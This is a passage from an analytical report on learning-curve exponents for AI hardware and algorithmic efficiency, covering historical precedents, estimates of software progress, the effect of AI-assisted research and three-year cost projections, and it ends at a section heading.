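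An exponent for inference therefore has to be estimated for a fixed model, response speed and level of use. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) describes a benchmark that continuously tests popular open-source inference software on hundreds of chips. Measurements like these would be a better basis for α than chip specifications, but they don't yet cover enough generations of chips. Better software also lowers the cost of inference, so a hardware exponent would have to hold the software constant.

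### Which precedent chips resemble

The range for AI chips, 0.3 to 0.45, overlaps the upper half of electricity's range and the bottom of bandwidth's. But the rates behind these exponents are very different.

| Technology | Annual fall in unit cost or price | Annual growth in cumulative deployment | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coal-fired electricity, 1902–1970 | 3% | 10–13% | 0.27 to 0.35 |
| US internet transit, 1998–2006 | 35% | 90% | 0.66 |
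| AI chips, dashboard rates | 33% | 150% | 0.44 |

The price of AI computing has fallen about ten times as fast as the cost of electricity did, and its deployment has grown more than ten times as fast. These differences mostly cancel out in α, as they did for bandwidth. The two technologies also improved in different ways, since coal-fired electricity became cheaper mainly through fuel savings, whereas energy is a small part of the cost of AI computing.

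A match with one of the historical ranges was also very likely from the start, because together they cover everything from 0.2 to 1, and α can't exceed 1 while spending is growing. Only an α below 0.2 would have matched none of them.

AI chips most closely resemble telephone switches in how they improved, even though their α is lower. Both depended on progress that the wider semiconductor industry had paid for, and both fell suddenly in price when a new generation arrived. The lower α comes from faster growth in spending. If real spending on AI chips had grown by 10% a year instead of 68%, with the same gains in price-performance, α would have been 0.81, well inside the range for switches. Computing as a whole has an even higher α because, as Douglas and Verstyuk found, its long-run growth came almost entirely from falling prices.

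The record so far is consistent with either outside progress or deployment driving chip prices, but the two imply different growth in price-performance once spending slows. If spending growth falls to 10% a year and outside progress drives prices, price-performance could keep growing by 49% a year, and α would rise to 0.81. If deployment drives prices and α stays at 0.44, price-performance would grow by only about 8% a year.

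As in the fibre boom, investors in AI are building quickly in expectation of future demand. But in the fibre crash, carriers with too much capacity sold it below cost, while in 2026 chip and memory suppliers could charge far more than cost. The effect of a glut of AI chips would also be shorter, because chips generally last several years and fibre lasts decades.

The surge in 2023 is the closest thing to a test of whether deployment makes AI chips cheaper. Cumulative capacity grew fourfold between the first quarter of 2023 and the second quarter of 2024. With an α of 0.44, the price of computing should have fallen by 46%, but it fell by only 6%. The price then dropped steeply with Blackwell, but Nvidia takes years to design a chip and had probably settled much of Blackwell's design before the surge. Revenue from the surge could still have paid for research on later generations, in which case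 the effect of deployment would appear with a delay. The prices of Rubin chips could help show whether this happened, but Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had recorded no Rubin sales by July 2026, and the memory shortage will make their prices harder to interpret.

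## Applying the exponent to algorithmic progress

Better chips lower the price of each calculation, while better methods improve algorithmic efficiency by reducing the number of calculations an AI system needs. Several estimates put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year, compared with 1.49-fold for chip price-performance, so better methods have probably reduced the cost of AI more than better chips have. But this progress is hard to express as a learning exponent, because it isn't clear what should count as cumulative deployment for a method.

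The term "algorithmic progress" is also slightly misleading, because most estimates of it include the effect of better training data, which can save as much computation as a better algorithm. Anson Ho therefore prefers "software progress" in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*.

### Training computation for a fixed performance

The oldest method takes the performance of one model and looks for later models that matched it with less training computation. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) cites a 2020 estimate by Hernandez and Brown that the computation needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, halved every 16 months until 2019, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, the usual reference was a 2024 study of 231 models by Ho, Besiroglu and others. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *Efficiency vs Capability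 in the Intelligence Explosion* that the study found a halving time of 8.4 months for 2012 to 2023, or a gain of 2.7-fold a year.

Newer estimates are mostly higher and very uncertain. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined scores from 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, C, and related it to training computation, F:

C = k ln F + b

k is the capability gained from more computation, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k comes from families of Llama models, because models in one family share the same methods and differ mainly in size. With k at 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The result depends heavily on k. The annual gain is fourfold using the Llama 2 models and 20-fold using the Llama 3.1 models, and the full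 range covers factors of 1 to 50.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses only the most efficient model at each date and reaches a much higher figure. Such models are often distilled, meaning they are trained on the output of a larger model, and the computation used to train the larger model usually isn't counted in the total.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) separates progress shared by the whole field from the advantages of particular companies. In its data on 809 models, shared progress reduced the computation needed for a given score 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024. That is about 3.5-fold a year, measured between the midpoints of the two periods.

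### Retraining old designs

Published models differ in many ways at once, so comparing them can't show which change saved the computation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained old and new designs, changing one feature at a time. In small models, combining all the improvements they tested reduced the required computation 7.9-fold. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a 21.7-fold reduction, so the improvements partly overlap.

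Most of the historical gain appeared only at larger scale. The Transformer, the design behind current language models, replaced an older design called the LSTM after 2017, and its advantage grows as training runs get bigger. By extrapolation, switching to the Transformer cut the computing needed by a factor of 352 at the scale of 2023 training runs. A better balance between model size and training data cut it by another factor of 3.7, and changes that work equally well at any scale cut it by a factor of only 2.6. Together, these reduced the computing needed about 3,360-fold over 11 years, or 2.1-fold a year.

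The measured rate therefore depends on which older design is used as the reference. Suppose a company trains a series of modern models, each with a larger computing budget than the last. Their efficiency appears to improve by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but stays constant at twice that of an ordinary Transformer.

The experiments left out most gains from better data. They also used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and Anson Ho points out that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude. However, Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* also finds a fairly low rate, 1.6-fold a year, when data and model size stay fixed.

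### What falling prices leave for algorithms

Prices are evidence of how efficient inference is. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) calculated the cost of running whole benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. They estimated how fast the cost of achieving a given score fell, using only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score.

To remove the effect of competition, they repeated the calculation with open-weight models, which any company can download and sell access to, so prices should stay close to cost. They then removed the effect of hardware improvements.

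| Annual fall in price for a fixed score | Science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Competition mathematics (AIME) |
|---|---|---|
| All models | 5.3-fold | 11.7-fold |
| Open-weight models only | 4.6-fold | 4.7-fold |
| Open-weight models, after removing hardware gains | 3.2-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 90% interval for the last row | 1.5 to 6.8 | 1.4 to 7.9 |

After the correction for cheaper hardware, about threefold a year is left for algorithms. The paper removes a 30% annual fall in hardware cost, but the title of the source it cites gives a 30% rise in performance per dollar, which is only a 23% fall in cost. The inconsistency doesn't change the result much. Using the 30% rise instead gives 3.5-fold a year for science questions, and using Epoch AI's more recent figure of 1.49-fold gives 3.1-fold.

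The choice of models matters much more. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model, not just the best value at each date, they found no clear efficiency gain on the science questions. The estimate was 0.85-fold a year, with an interval of 0.4 to 1.7. The threefold rate therefore describes what a careful buyer could get, and many new models didn't match it.

Competition may also have affected open-weight prices. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, finds a break in token prices in May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o and the Chinese company DeepSeek started a price war. Almost all the price data in *The Price of Progress* come from after that break. If companies that host open-weight models also cut their margins, some of the threefold gain isn't technical progress.

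Tadepalli pools four measures, giving half the weight to the price estimate and a sixth each to the 2024 language-model study, an image-recognition study and the retraining experiments. The pooled rate is 2.5-fold a year (0.92 in natural logarithms), with a 95% range of 1.5-fold to 7.5-fold. Tadepalli includes only the 2.6-fold part of the retraining gain that doesn't depend on scale. Including the full gain would raise the pooled rate to 2.8-fold a year.

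*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three well-known estimates with halving times of six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because one measures training, one measures inference prices, and one is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Anson Ho's best guess for training is a 10-fold gain a year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold. A threefold gain a year is a reasonable central figure for the calculations below, but the true rate could easily be half or twice that.

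### Choosing a measure of experience

Sahal's identity gives the exponent α as the logarithm of the efficiency gain divided by the logarithm of the growth in some measure of experience. If efficiency triples each year and chip capacity grows 2.5-fold, α = ln 3/ln 2.5 = 1.20. Frontier training computation, the amount developers use for their largest models, has grown fivefold a year, which gives α = ln 3/ln 5 = 0.68.

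Research labour is another candidate, since researchers find the new methods. Tadepalli estimates that staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. The table compares these measures with several others. The last column uses the 90% interval for the science questions, 1.54 to 6.75.

| Measure of experience | Annual growth | α for a threefold gain | α across the 90% interval |
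|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier training computation | 5-fold | 0.68 | 0.27 to 1.19 |
| Installed AI chip capacity | 3.3-fold | 0.92 | 0.36 to 1.60 |
| Company staff and experimental computing combined | 3.2-fold | 0.96 | 0.38 to 1.66 |
| Computing power of new chips | 2.5-fold | 1.20 | 0.47 to 2.08 |
| Staff at leading AI companies | 2.4-fold | 1.28 | 0.50 to 2.22 |
| Research and engineering staff across the sector | 1.23-fold | 5.3 | 2.1 to 9.2 |

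The same threefold gain produces exponents from 0.68 to 5.3. The arithmetic in every row is correct, but the growth rates cover different periods, and the identity would give an exponent for any growing quantity. The exponents for staff use the same formula but measure returns to research. Using the pooled efficiency rate, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of research input brings 1.07 doublings of efficiency, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

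### Why effective compute pushes α towards 1

Many forecasts combine chips and algorithms in one quantity, effective compute, which is physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Let h be the annual gain in hardware price-performance, a the algorithmic gain and d the growth of physical capacity, all as logarithmic rates. The cost of a unit of effective compute falls at h + a. Cumulative effective compute grows at d + a, because better algorithms make each chip count for more. The exponent is therefore

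α = (h + a)/(d + a)

With h = ln 1.49, a = ln 3 and d = ln 2.5, the exponent is 1.50/2.01, or 0.74. This gives a learning rate of 40%, compared with 26% for chips alone.

The algorithmic gain appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so α moves towards 1 as a grows, whatever caused the gain.

| Annual algorithmic gain | α for effective compute | Annual fall in its cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 33% |
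| 1.54-fold | 0.62 | 56% |
| 3-fold | 0.74 | 78% |
| 6.75-fold | 0.82 | 90% |
| 60-fold | 0.90 | 99% |

Suppose university mathematicians discovered all the new algorithms and gave them away. AI companies would have learned nothing from deployment, but α would still be 0.74. If a company doubled its chip purchases, the algorithms would not improve, so the 40% learning rate would greatly exaggerate the saving.

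The combined exponent, α, also makes the cost estimate look more precise than it is. Across the 90% interval for the algorithmic gain, α rises only from 0.62 to 0.82, but the cost remaining after one year ranges from 44% of its starting level down to 10%.

The exponent of 0.74 applies to the 7.5-fold growth of effective compute, which gives a predicted 78% annual fall in cost. Applying it to the 2.5-fold growth of physical capacity would give 49%, which is too low.

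This mistake is easy to make with published growth rates. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies annual growth factors of 1.5 for hardware, 2.5 for investment and 3 for algorithms, and rounds the product down to 10-fold annual growth in effective compute. Its 2.5 is growth in spending on hardware, whereas Epoch AI's 2.5 is growth in the computing power of the chips sold. Epoch AI's figure already includes better price-performance, so multiplying it by 1.5 would count the hardware gain twice.

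### What an exponent above 1 would mean

An exponent of 1.20 has a strange implication if we read it as an ordinary learning curve. To find the cost of all future units, we add up the unit cost from today's cumulative deployment, X₀, onwards. When α is above 1, the total approaches a limit:

total future cost = C₀X₀/(α − 1)

Suppose a manufacturer has made a million units and the next one costs $100, so C₀X₀ is $100 million. At α = 1.2, expanding cumulative output 100-fold costs $301 million, and expanding it a millionfold costs $468 million. The total would never exceed $500 million, however many more units were made, so a finite budget would buy unlimited deployment. At α = 0.74, the same expansions cost $889 million and $13.6 billion, and the total grows without limit.

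An exponent of 1.20 would imply that an AI company could buy unlimited chips for a fixed sum, which is impossible. The exponent is this high because the measure of cost includes algorithmic progress and the measure of deployment doesn't. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a task, but they don't make chips cheaper. The telephone switch data had the same problem, because the price included quality improvements that the count of lines left out. If we measure both cost and deployment in effective compute, α stays below 1 as long as real spending on chips is growing.

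### Use, research or scale

Deployment could improve algorithms in several ways. A company that serves millions of users can see where its model fails and collect examples for training the next one. Operating at that scale also shows engineers where they are wasting computation. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* suggests that scarce capacity may lead companies to work harder on efficient serving. However, no published study appears to measure how much efficiency improves per token served.

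Revenue also links deployment to algorithmic progress, though less directly. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Such growth would be hard to finance without paying customers, or investors who expected them. Some of the money pays for experiments that lead to better methods, so deployment can contribute to progress even if engineers learn nothing from serving users.

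The timing of early progress is evidence against learning from use. The computation needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, before OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Image recognition had some commercial uses by then, but researchers made much of this progress in published experiments that anyone could copy.

Differences in efficiency between models from the same company are also evidence against serving experience as an explanation. Mertens and colleagues found that, after allowing for company, release period and training computation, models at the 90th percentile of efficiency used computation 41 times as effectively as those at the 10th. Two models that one company releases at about the same time can draw on the same experience with users, so that experience can't explain most of the gap. Specialisation, training data and experimentation are more likely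 causes.

Scale can produce an apparent learning curve without any new ideas. In the retraining experiments, efficiency relative to an LSTM rose by 63% a year while training computation grew 4.1-fold. Dividing the first logarithmic rate by the second gives an α of 0.35, even though the modern design stayed the same throughout. A company would get this gain by training larger models, without serving any customers.

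Scale can't explain why small models have improved so much. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the computation needed for a modest score on a general-knowledge benchmark fell 50-fold. Shared progress and company-specific techniques both contributed. At the frontier, however, computation accounts for 80–90% of performance, and the best models used about 5,000 times as much of it at the end of the period as at the start.

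Better data probably explains many of the gains in small models. Anson Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of a larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training computation. Distillation requires a larger model that someone has already paid to train, so the small model's efficiency comes partly from earlier spending on scale.

The evidence suggests that research and scale directly cause algorithmic progress, while deployment helps to pay for them. A two-factor model could in principle measure each contribution, but company staff and chip capacity have grown at almost the same rate, 2.4-fold and 2.5-fold a year, so their effects are hard to separate. Measured against chip capacity, the causal exponent β would be zero if use accounted for none of the threefold annual gain, and 0.24 if it accounted for a fifth. The wartime shares of 40–67% would imply a β of 0.48 to 0.80, but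 they came from factory production and are a poor guide to research. It is safer to forecast algorithmic progress as a separate rate than to derive it from chip sales.

### When AI does the research

AI systems now do some of the research, so staff numbers no longer measure all the research input. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted them by staff time and rated how far AI had automated each one. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings, and the company published only the overall shares.

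The speedup from a 26% share depends on how well tasks can substitute for one another, so it need not be 26%. Suppose Claude had fully automated that share of the work and staff had moved to the remaining 74%. If every task is indispensable and nothing can make up for a slow one, research capacity rises by at most a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35. With the limited substitution that Tadepalli assumes, the maximum factor is about 2.2. The real increase was probably smaller, because leading a project under supervision falls short of automating it.

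Even a modest increase would change the exponent. A 1.35-fold rise over six months raises the annual logarithmic growth of research input from 0.86, the figure for staff alone, to 1.46. If efficiency still improved threefold a year, α measured against research would fall from 1.28 to 0.75. An analyst who counted only staff would miss the change and might conclude that human researchers had become more productive.

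Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gives a separate sign of AI's contribution. Contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, added code that would have taken very high effort on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% in the second quarter of 2026. This measures output on one software project, so it can't show how much faster OpenAI found better algorithms.

AI-led research also gives companies a new way to use chips to improve algorithms. More efficient models let a company run more AI researchers on the same chips, and those researchers may find further efficiencies. Tadepalli calculates that this loop could keep accelerating without more chips or staff only if each doubling of research input more than doubles efficiency and AI takes over the remaining human tasks quickly enough. Both conditions held in 49% of simulations, though Tadepalli warns that this figure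 is not a probability.

If the loop did accelerate, no constant α based on chips could describe it, because costs would fall faster and faster while physical deployment stayed the same. Several things could slow the loop, however. Experiments need computing power, which the model leaves out. A July 2026 report listed by Epoch AI argues that even millions of automated researchers could struggle to divide up their work and combine the results. If many efficiency gains appear only in very large training runs, a fixed stock of chips would also limit what the researchers could find.

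### Cost per token and cost per completed task

AI companies usually charge by the token, but customers want finished work. The two costs are related by

cost per completed task = price per token × tokens per attempt / success rate

Suppose an old model costs $10 per million tokens, uses 2,000 tokens per attempt and succeeds half the time. Each completed task then costs 4 cents. A newer model costs $2 per million tokens but reasons at length, using 20,000 tokens per attempt, and succeeds 80% of the time. The token price has fallen by 80%, but a completed task now costs 5 cents. If cumulative deployment grew 10-fold in the meantime, α is 0.70 for tokens and −0.10 for completed tasks.

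The formula assumes that failed attempts cost nothing beyond their tokens and that recognising a success is free. If a person paid $30 an hour spends a minute checking each answer, each attempt costs another 50 cents. A completed task then costs $1.04 with the old model and 68 cents with the new one, so the new model is worth its higher price per attempt.

Token prices also fall at different rates in different parts of the market. Du reports a 600-fold drop in the price per million input tokens, from $60 for GPT-3 in 2020 to 10 cents for Gemini 2.0 Flash in 2025. Prices halved every 1.1 years in the cheapest tier and every 1.55 years in the middle tier. Flagship prices showed no clear trend, because new reasoning models launched at high prices. These halving times are a poor measure of progress at fixed quality, since Du sorts models into tiers partly by price. A mid-tier model that becomes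 cheap enough moves to the bottom tier, so its full price cut doesn't appear in either trend.

Pricing a whole benchmark run avoids some of these problems, because it counts all the tokens a model uses. This is one reason Gundlach and colleagues found price falls of roughly 5-fold to 10-fold a year, while an earlier Epoch AI study of token prices found falls of 9-fold to 900-fold. The two studies also covered different periods and models. But the price of a benchmark run still isn't the price of completed tasks, because the customer pays for wrong answers as well as right ones.

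The price study also found that the cost of running the best model rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, depending on the benchmark. Customers could buy last year's performance for much less, but the best performance required larger models and longer reasoning. With chip capacity growing 2.5-fold a year, even a threefold annual rise in cost gives an α of −1.20, the negative of the exponent for a threefold efficiency gain.

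A learning exponent for AI services would ideally relate the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks to the cumulative number completed. There appears to be no public count of such tasks. Tokens are a poor substitute, because using ten times as many tokens for the same job would count as ten times as much experience.

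## Projecting AI costs and checking the projection

Projecting AI hardware costs requires a value for α and a path for cumulative capacity. The historical ranges for α are 0.2 to 0.4 for electricity, 0.5 to 1 for telephone switching and 0.4 to 0.8 for bandwidth. An analyst has to weight these ranges, then combine them with the short record for AI chips.

### Combining the ranges

The simplest method gives the three technologies equal weight and treats every value of α within each technology's range as equally likely. The resulting median α is 0.56, and 80% of the values lie between 0.26 and 0.85.

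Another method gives more weight to the technologies that AI chips resemble most. Chips have improved in much the same way as telephone switches, and their deployment has grown at a pace closer to bandwidth's than to electricity's. Weights of one half for switching, one third for bandwidth and one sixth for electricity raise the median to 0.64. This is further from the 0.3 to 0.45 observed for chips, because α also depends on how fast spending grows, which a similarity in engineering doesn't capture. Giving electricity more weight because its α is closest to that of chips would use the chip data twice.

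Using a wider reference class avoids the need to choose weights. The 51 technologies that Lafond and colleagues studied have a median α of 0.61, and the middle 80% range from 0.26 to 1.19. Many of the highest values belong to products whose output hardly grew. In the seven cases where cumulative output grew by more than 0.3 a year in logarithms, the median α is 0.38. AI chip capacity has grown by about 0.92 a year, faster than any of the 51. Laser diodes come closest, at 0.82, and their α is 0.27.

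### Three successes are a small sample

The midpoints of the ranges for electricity, telephony and the internet (0.3, 0.75 and 0.6) give an average α of 0.55. If the three were a random sample of technologies, the 95% interval for that average would run from about 0 to 1.1, so we can learn very little from three cases alone. The cases also aren't fully independent, since digital switches and internet equipment both benefited from better chips.

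They are also not a random sample, because people remember technologies that became cheap and widespread. Larger datasets have a similar problem. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies, chosen mainly by what data was available, and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant, including nuclear power, crude oil, corn and combined-cycle gas plants. This made sense for a study of improving technologies, but a forecaster doesn't know in advance which technologies will improve. Lafond and colleagues drew their 51 technologies from the 53 that remained.

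A rough correction is to assign an α of zero to all 13 dropped technologies. The median α across all 64 technologies then falls from 0.61 to 0.45, and more than a tenth of them show no improvement. This may be too pessimistic for AI chips, which have already improved for years. But coal-fired electricity had improved for nearly seventy years before 1970, so a long record of improvement doesn't rule out a reversal.

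The chips' own record should count for more than any of these pools. The regression on first differences gave an α of 0.31 with a standard error of about 0.1, which is probably too small. With a standard error of 0.15 instead, and a standard deviation of 0.22 for the equally weighted precedents, weighting each estimate by its precision gives

α = (0.55/0.22² + 0.31/0.15²) / (1/0.22² + 1/0.15²) = 0.39

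The standard deviation of the combined estimate is 0.12, so the 80% range is 0.23 to 0.55. The table shows the same calculation for each pool.

| Starting pool | Median α | Middle 80% | α after adding the chip record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three precedents, equal weights | 0.56 | 0.26 to 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Three precedents, weighted by similarity | 0.64 | 0.32 to 0.90 | 0.42 |
| 51 improving technologies | 0.61 | 0.26 to 1.19 | 0.34 |
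| 64 technologies, 13 of them with α = 0 | 0.45 | 0 to 1.11 | 0.33 |

The final estimates differ by less than 0.1, so the choice of weights matters less once the chip record is included.

### A three-year hardware projection

If cumulative AI chip capacity keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it will grow 15.6-fold in three years. The table shows how far the price of a unit of computing would fall at that rate and at three others.

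| Annual growth in cumulative capacity | Growth over three years | α = 0.2 | α = 0.3 | α = 0.44 | α = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3-fold | 2.2-fold | 15% | 21% | 29% | 38% |
| 1.8-fold | 5.8-fold | 30% | 41% | 54% | 65% |
| 2.5-fold | 15.6-fold | 42% | 56% | 70% | 81% |
| 3.3-fold | 35.9-fold | 51% | 66% | 79% | 88% |

The 0.44 column uses the exponent from Epoch AI's dashboard. With the combined estimate of 0.39, the price falls by 66% if capacity grows 2.5-fold a year.

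If the running total of computing power sold grew only 1.3-fold a year, that would be a severe slump. When the total grows 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's sales make up 60% of it, so sales would have to halve for the total to grow only 1.3-fold the next year. If sales stayed flat, the total would still grow 2.8-fold in three years, and at an α of 0.44 the price would fall by 36%.

A shortage of electric power could cause a milder slowdown. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, while their power needs doubled every year. Performance per watt therefore rose by about 26% a year. If the power available for AI grew by only 30% a year, capacity could grow by about 64% a year, and with an α of 0.44, costs would fall by 48% over three years.

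These slower scenarios assume that deployment causes the price decline. At 2.5-fold annual growth, an α of 0.44 gives almost the same forecast as a constant 49% annual gain in price-performance, but the two diverge if growth slows to 1.3-fold a year. At that slower rate, the price falls by 29% in three years under Wright's law, but by 70% if all progress comes from causes other than deployment. If other causes raise price-performance by 33% a year and the causal exponent is 0.13, the price falls by 62%. In a slump, the forecast depends more on which explanation is right than on the precise value of α.

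### Which uncertainty is largest

The projected change in log price is α multiplied by the log of capacity growth, so a given percentage error in either one has the same effect. The combined α of 0.39 has a standard deviation of 0.12, or about 31% of its value. Capacity growth of 2.5-fold a year for three years is about four doublings, and 31% of that is about 1.2 doublings. The capacity forecast therefore contributes more uncertainty than α only if its typical error is larger than that.

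Price shocks may matter more than either. Across 53 technologies, Farmer and Lafond found that faster improvement went with larger yearly shocks:

yearly shock = 0.02 + 0.76 × annual rate of improvement

The improvement rate and the yearly shock are both in logarithmic units. AI chips have improved at a rate of 0.40, for which the formula gives a yearly shock of 0.32. This is plausible because it falls between the measured shocks for transistors (0.24) and computer memory (0.38). If shocks are independent and permanent, the typical error after three years is 0.56.

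| Source of uncertainty | Assumption | Typical error in price after three years |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.39, give or take 0.12 | Factor of 1.4 |
| Deployment | Capacity grows 1.9- to 3.3-fold a year | Factor of 1.4 |
| Price shocks | 0.32 a year | Factor of 1.8 |
| All three | Errors are independent | Factor of 2.1 |

The deployment range is a judgement. If it included the slump, deployment would matter more than α, because slowing from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold growth at an α of 0.39 would leave the price more than twice as high. The assumptions in the table give a central forecast of a 66% fall in price, with an 80% range of 13% to 87%.

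### Adding algorithmic progress

With algorithmic progress as a separate term, the cost of reaching a fixed level of AI performance is

cost after t years = cost today × (X/X₀)^(−α) × A^(−t)

A is the annual gain in algorithmic efficiency. If A is 3, algorithms lower the cost 27-fold in three years. Hardware, with an α of 0.39, lowers it another 2.9-fold, so the total reduction is about 79-fold, to 1.3% of the starting cost.

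Algorithms also contribute most of the uncertainty. For science questions, the price study by Gundlach and colleagues gives a 90% interval of 1.54- to 6.75-fold a year, which compounds to 3.7- to 308-fold over three years. Combining this with the hardware errors gives a 90% range of about 6-fold to 1,000-fold for the total reduction. Even this range assumes that future progress will resemble past progress, because the study's interval reflects only the uncertainty in measuring the past.

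A projection that starts from the price of AI services should leave out the separate hardware term, because service prices already reflect cheaper chips. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) tracked the cheapest available model at each level of performance and found that the price per token fell about 35-fold a year. Responses to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times as long each year, so the paper estimates that the effective price fell roughly 16-fold a year.

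### Testing the method on 2024 and 2025

A fair test of Wright's law would fit α to data up to the end of 2023, forecast 2024 to 2026, and compare the errors with those of a forecast that assumes a constant yearly decline. Only part of this test is possible with the available data, because Epoch AI's price-performance series runs from 2023 to 2025.

The 2023 data alone are useless for forecasting. Price-performance fell slightly between the first and last quarters while cumulative capacity more than doubled, so a regression on first differences gives an α of −0.02. An analyst using that estimate would have forecast a small price rise by the end of 2025.

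The older GPU trends give a better forecast. The 33% annual gain in price-performance and Epoch AI's estimate of 2.3-fold annual growth in Nvidia's computing power gave an α of 0.34. The Wright's law forecast combines this α with the actual growth in cumulative capacity. The rival forecast extends the 33% annual gain, so the price falls 25% a year. The table compares both forecasts with the price record.

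| Quarter | Growth in capacity since Q4 2023 | Actual fall in price | Wright's law, α = 0.34 | Constant yearly decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2024 | 1.8-fold | 8% | 19% | 13% |
| Q4 2024 | 3.3-fold | 31% | 33% | 25% |
| Q2 2025 | 6.0-fold | 54% | 46% | 34% |
| Q4 2025 | 10.5-fold | 62% | 55% | 43% |

Wright's law was closer than the constant decline in every quarter shown except the first. But this result depends on two choices that an analyst could reasonably make differently. Counting the GB300 chip at its 8-bit speed reduces the actual fall to 53%. Starting from the 40% annual gain for the GPUs that machine-learning researchers used most raises the forecast fall to about 60% under Wright's law and 49% under the constant decline. Wright's law still does better with either change alone, but the constant decline does better with both.

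The test also favours Wright's law because it uses the amount of capacity companies actually bought, which a forecaster in 2023 would not have known. The estimate of 2.3-fold growth also uses some data from after 2023. Most of the actual fall came from a single chip generation, Blackwell, so the test provides far less evidence than eight quarters of data would suggest.

Korinek and McKelvey provide a partial check for the United States, because they estimate computing from electricity use instead of chip sales. Between 2023 and 2025, American AI computing grew 9.8-fold and spending on it grew 5.9-fold, so the cost per unit fell by 40%. Adjusting for inflation of 3% a year gives an α of about 0.25. They assume that the rental price of each type of chip stays constant, so this estimate includes the gains from newer chips but not price changes for existing ones.

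Data for 2026 probably won't show whether Wright's law or a constant rate of decline predicts prices better. If capacity grows 2.5-fold during the year, Wright's law with an α of 0.34 predicts a 27% fall in price, and the constant decline predicts 25%. The forecasts are similar because 2.5-fold growth is close to the 2.3-fold rate used to estimate α. They would differ substantially only if capacity grew much faster or slower, and the memory shortage will distort prices in the meantime.

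### Cost assumptions in published models

Published forecasts disagree about what makes AI cheaper, so they would react differently to a slowdown in deployment. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the economy, has no learning curve. Hardware efficiency, H, grows with research spending, I:

growth rate of H = θ × H^(−φ) × I^λ

θ sets the overall pace, φ makes further gains harder as efficiency rises, and λ measures the return to research spending. The default growth rates are 27.5% a year for hardware and 70% for software at the start. With the default λ of 0.14, doubling hardware research spending raises the growth rate by only 10%. Growth also slows towards a physical ceiling, by default 100,000 times the starting efficiency, so a tenfold improvement cuts the growth rate by a further fifth.

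In *GATE*, rapid deployment makes computing more expensive because factories and suppliers can't expand quickly. With the default settings, adding capacity at a rate of 25% of the existing stock per year costs about twice the normal price per unit, and adding it at 100% per year costs ten times as much. AI capacity has recently grown at close to 100% per year while prices fell, so the default penalty looks too steep. Nvidia's high margins can't explain the difference, because the model's starting price for an H100, about $40,000, already includes them.

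*From AGI to ASI* assumes that the cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold every year. It multiplies a 1.5-fold gain in hardware by a threefold gain in algorithms and rounds the result down from 4.5. At a fourfold rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $15,000 in eight years and just under $1,000 in ten. As in Moore's law, the projected cost depends only on time, so a collapse in chip sales would not change it.

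The ten-year figure depends heavily on the algorithmic rate. If the hardware gain stays the same and the algorithmic rate varies across the 90% interval from Gundlach and colleagues, the $1 billion job would cost between nine cents and about $230,000. *From AGI to ASI* acknowledges that more advanced systems may need much more computing, so the cost of useful work could fall more slowly than the cost of today's workloads.

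AI 2027 projected a running total equivalent to 18 million H100s for 2025, close to Epoch AI's later estimate that the equivalent of 20 million had been sold. In AI 2027's forecast, the cost per H100-equivalent falls by 40% from 2025 to 2027 while capacity grows 5.6-fold. This implies an α of 0.30, compared with 0.37 for the whole forecast.

The table compares three-year reductions in cost. The *GATE* row assumes constant research spending and ignores the ceilings.

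| Forecast | What lowers hardware cost | Hardware gain | Algorithmic gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GATE* | Research spending | 2.2-fold | 5-fold |
| *From AGI to ASI* | Time | 3.4-fold | 27-fold |
| Wright's law with α = 0.39 and 2.5-fold growth | Cumulative capacity | 2.9-fold | 27-fold |

The hardware forecasts are similar for the next three years as long as capacity keeps growing quickly. Most of the disagreement is about algorithms. Davidson and Hadshar's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) uses experience curves, so its costs depend on cumulative output and would fall more slowly if production slowed, unlike those in *From AGI to ASI*.

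### Signs that the projection is failing

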